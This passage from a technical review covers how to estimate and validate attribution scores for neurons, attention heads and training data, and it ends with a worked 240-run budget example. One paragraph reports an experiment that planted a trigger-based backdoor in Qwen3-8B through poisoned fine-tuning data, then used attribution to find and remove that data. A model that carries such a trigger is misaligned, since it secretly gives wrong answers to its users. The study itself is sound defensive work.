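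The bound covers only each component's average effect on its own. It doesn't rule out the backup pair's large joint effect, or a component that matters only when a particular name appears in the prompt. Kramár and colleagues recommend running the diagnostic when missing a component would be a serious problem and skipping it otherwise.

### Guided-AP: correcting the estimates that nobody tests

Even a tight bound leaves the untested estimates as inaccurate as before. Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses some of the exact tests to correct them. For a single prompt and a budget of 256 tests per layer, it works as follows:

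1. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Test eight random neurons from each group, 64 in all, and record each error (the exact effect minus the estimate).
3. Add the median of these errors to the estimate of every untested neuron.
4. Spend the other 192 tests on the largest remaining estimates and replace them with the exact effects.

Using the median keeps a few unusual neurons from distorting the correction. If three errors are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, the median is 0.03 but the mean is 0.18, which would be far too large a correction for most neurons. Applying the same correction to every neuron can help only if the errors tend to have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign in 43 to 51 percent of the cases, depending on the task.

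The 17 to 26 percent reduction in mean absolute error mentioned earlier compares Guided-AP with spending the same runtime on testing the largest estimates. It was measured on 100 groups of prompts per task, and was smallest for indirect object identification (IOI) and largest for factual completion. The table comes from a smaller comparison on 30 groups per task and gives the total absolute error as a percentage of the total absolute effect. The second-order methods corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

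| Method | IOI | Facts | Subject–verb agreement | Seconds per layer, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| Testing the largest estimates | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% | 2.6 |
| One second-order step | 1.32% | 1.76% | 1.03% | 18.7 |
| Five second-order steps | 1.31% | 1.76% | 0.93% | 169.2 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% | 2.7 |
| Testing every neuron | 0% | 0% | 0% | 125.2 |

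Five second-order steps took longer than testing every neuron exactly, so they are hard to justify for single neurons. Guided-AP does have an advantage, but it reduces errors that already totaled less than 2 percent. The time it saves depends on the accuracy required. Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to bring the average error below 1 percent on IOI, while testing the largest estimates took 16.4 seconds. For subject–verb agreement, 32 ordinary tests were enough and took 0.4 seconds. On factual prompts, Guided-AP did not reach this target.

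Some of the shared error may come from rounding. Every exact effect subtracts the same unpatched output, so a rounding error in that output shifts all the effects equally. When Zhang and colleagues computed the reference outputs at higher precision, the improvements on Gemma fell to between 10 and 23 percent. Using the higher precision for the 256 tests as well raised them to between 16 and 25 percent, so rounding doesn't explain most of the improvement.

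### When a correction misleads

The 64 neurons have to be representative, because large estimates evidently have unusual errors. When Zhang and colleagues used the median error of the 256 largest estimates to shift all the others, the error on two of the three Gemma tasks was nearly twice as high as with no shift.

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, reached a similar conclusion about feature and data attribution. They trained neural networks on quick, noisy measurements to predict attribution scores. Random noise only slowed learning, but systematic error made the networks learn the wrong scores. A correction should therefore be based on a few representative tests, even noisy ones, rather than on precise tests of an unusual group.

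Someone who studies many prompts can learn a separate correction for each component. For each combination of model and task, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads across 50 prompt groups. They averaged each measured head's errors and added the result to its average estimate on 100 new groups. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75 percent in one model and 79 percent in the other, with no exact tests on the new prompts. The measurements covered only 13 to 18 percent of the heads, so much of the error must have been concentrated in a few of them.

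That comparison is with uncorrected estimates, which need no exact tests. For short analyses with equal total compute, exactly testing the largest estimates worked better than the correction. Zhang and colleagues project that the correction's benefit outweighs its extra compute after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts on the tasks where it helps. It gave no clear benefit for subject–verb agreement, and on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B it raised the error by 52 percent. The team had measured heads mainly on prompts where the heads' estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts may not have been typical.

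A correction reduces an average error only if it has the same sign as the error and is less than twice the error's size. If the true error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 overshoots but still reduces the size of the error to 0.05. A correction of 0.25 increases it to 0.15, and one of −0.02 increases it to 0.12.

Choosing which components to test requires the size of their errors rather than the average. Suppose one head's errors on four prompts are all 0.3, while another's are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Adding 0.3 to each estimate corrects the first head, so testing it is unnecessary. The second head should get the exact tests because its errors average zero and no constant correction would help. Zhang and Wang's reliability score, which flags estimates with high curvature, also concerns only the size of the error.

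Learning the likely sizes from earlier prompts doesn't always beat testing the largest estimates. With 16 tests per prompt and total compute matched over a projected 10,000 prompts, learning the sizes lowered the error by 12 percent on IOI in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29 percent on the same task in Qwen2.5-7B.

### A common procedure

Nobody has tested a single procedure on input features, training data and model components together. The evidence supports a common sequence of steps for all three, though some steps extend results from one setting to the others.

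| Step | What studies have established | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the purpose, the intervention and the output | Changing the intervention or the output can change the exact ranking | Most disputes between methods should begin with this check |
| Test a random sample across all scores as well as the highest ones | This improves estimates for neurons | It would also help with input features and training examples |
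| Repeat noisy measurements | Two training runs per data subset make it possible to correct for noise | Tests with random replacement values need the same treatment |
| Report rank, size and missed items separately | A lower average error can leave recall unchanged | These three results are enough for most purposes |
| Compare with a simple method at equal total cost | Testing the largest estimates often beats more elaborate choices | Each setting has an equally useful simple method |

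*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for the first step. The paper uses logistic regression, where effects can be computed accurately. Switching the output from the loss to a logit changed the exact rankings, and so did switching the intervention from removing an example to giving it more weight. Better gradient estimates could not have removed these differences.

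The best output to use also depended on the method. In a CIFAR-10 training set with 20 percent wrong labels, Li and colleagues ranked images by their estimated harm to a trusted set. They scored each ranking's detection of wrong labels by the area under the precision–recall curve, which was 0.20 for random selection. Using the correct class's logit instead of the loss raised TracIn's score from 0.35 to 0.60 but lowered an inverse-Hessian method's from 0.54 to 0.42.

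Their experiments also show the value of comparing gradient methods with a simpler one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on data with poisoned examples, which taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. When the methods attributed the loss on the whole response, three of four gradient methods scored about 0.09 at finding the poisoned examples, slightly below random selection. Comparing the model's internal representations of the examples scored 0.49. When the answer's logit was used instead of the loss, TracIn reached 0.87, and retraining without the top 10 percent of examples in its ranking reduced the attack's success rate from 81 to about 5 percent. The retraining result is stronger evidence than the detection score because it measures the change a developer would want.

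Repeated measurements matter most for training data. *GRASP* (2026), for example, reports retraining on 30 fixed subsets with three random seeds to measure how much the results vary. In a fixed network, it is better to test more prompts than to repeat the same tests. When full retraining takes too much compute, retraining over a short window can serve as the exact test, but only for the data used in that window.

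### A budget of 240 training runs

Suppose a developer trains an image classifier on photographs from 400 suppliers and has to drop half of the suppliers. Adding up the influence scores of a supplier's photographs gives an estimate of how much that supplier helps with one important test image. The developer can do at most 240 training runs.

The first step follows from the purpose. The intervention is retraining from scratch on 200 suppliers, and the output is the log-odds of the correct class. The developer uses 200 of the runs on random halves of the suppliers, which include low-scoring suppliers as often as high-scoring ones. The developer still has to choose between testing more halves and doing more runs on each half.

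Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) analyse this trade-off in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. Let λ be the variance between repeated runs divided by the variance of the subsets' true average outputs. With R runs per subset, the expected Pearson correlation is approximately the true correlation divided by √(1 + λ/R), which is the noise ceiling again. They measured λ at 3.43 for a classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and at 0.19 and 0.39 for two fine-tuned language models. The table uses λ = 3.43 and assumes a true correlation of 0.5. Its standard errors are approximate.

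| Random halves | Runs on each | Expected correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

More runs per half bring the expected correlation closer to 0.5 but leave too few halves to measure it. Vary and colleagues recommend correcting for the noise instead, which requires at least two runs per subset. Half the squared difference between two runs, averaged over all subsets, estimates the noise variance. Subtracting half of this estimate from the variance of the two-run averages leaves the variance of the true outputs. For 100 halves, the correction divides 0.30 by 0.61 and recovers 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.15. Correcting the result for 40 halves would give a standard error of about 0.18. In Vary and colleagues' experiments, two runs per subset with a noise correction reproduced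 the usual five-run LDS with two to five times fewer training runs.

The developer can also use the same runs to check whether the scores have the right scale, by regressing the measured outputs on the predicted ones. A slope of 1 means that the scores need no rescaling. Noise in the measured outputs makes the slope estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

To look for missed suppliers, the developer can use the subset diagnostic and compare the average output with and without each supplier. Let s be the standard deviation of the true outputs across random halves of the suppliers. Each difference then has a standard error of about 0.33s. If all the suppliers had effects of equal size, each effect would be about 0.1s, while the 95 percent bound on a missed effect would be about 1.5s. With this budget, the developer can therefore rule out only missed suppliers with at least roughly 15 times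 the typical effect. Applying the diagnostic to training data is an inference, and it estimates a supplier's average effect when half of the suppliers are absent, not its leave-one-out effect.

The developer uses the last 40 runs to test the decision itself, training 20 models on the half with the highest scores and 20 on a half chosen by a simple rule, such as visual similarity to the test image. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.6s. If effects are additive and roughly normally distributed, a half chosen using scores with a true correlation of 0.5 should be about 8s better than a random one, and a half chosen by a rule with a correlation of 0.4 should be 6.4s better. Forty runs would probably detect that gap, but the 200 runs on random halves probably wouldn't.

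All these figures depend on λ, so the developer should estimate it from the first 20 or so halves before committing the rest of the budget. λ could be much higher if fewer suppliers are removed. If effects are additive, dropping 5 percent of the suppliers instead of half would cut the variance of the true outputs to about a fifth. With the same noise, λ would rise to about 18, and the expected correlation with two runs per subset would fall from 0.30 to 0.16.
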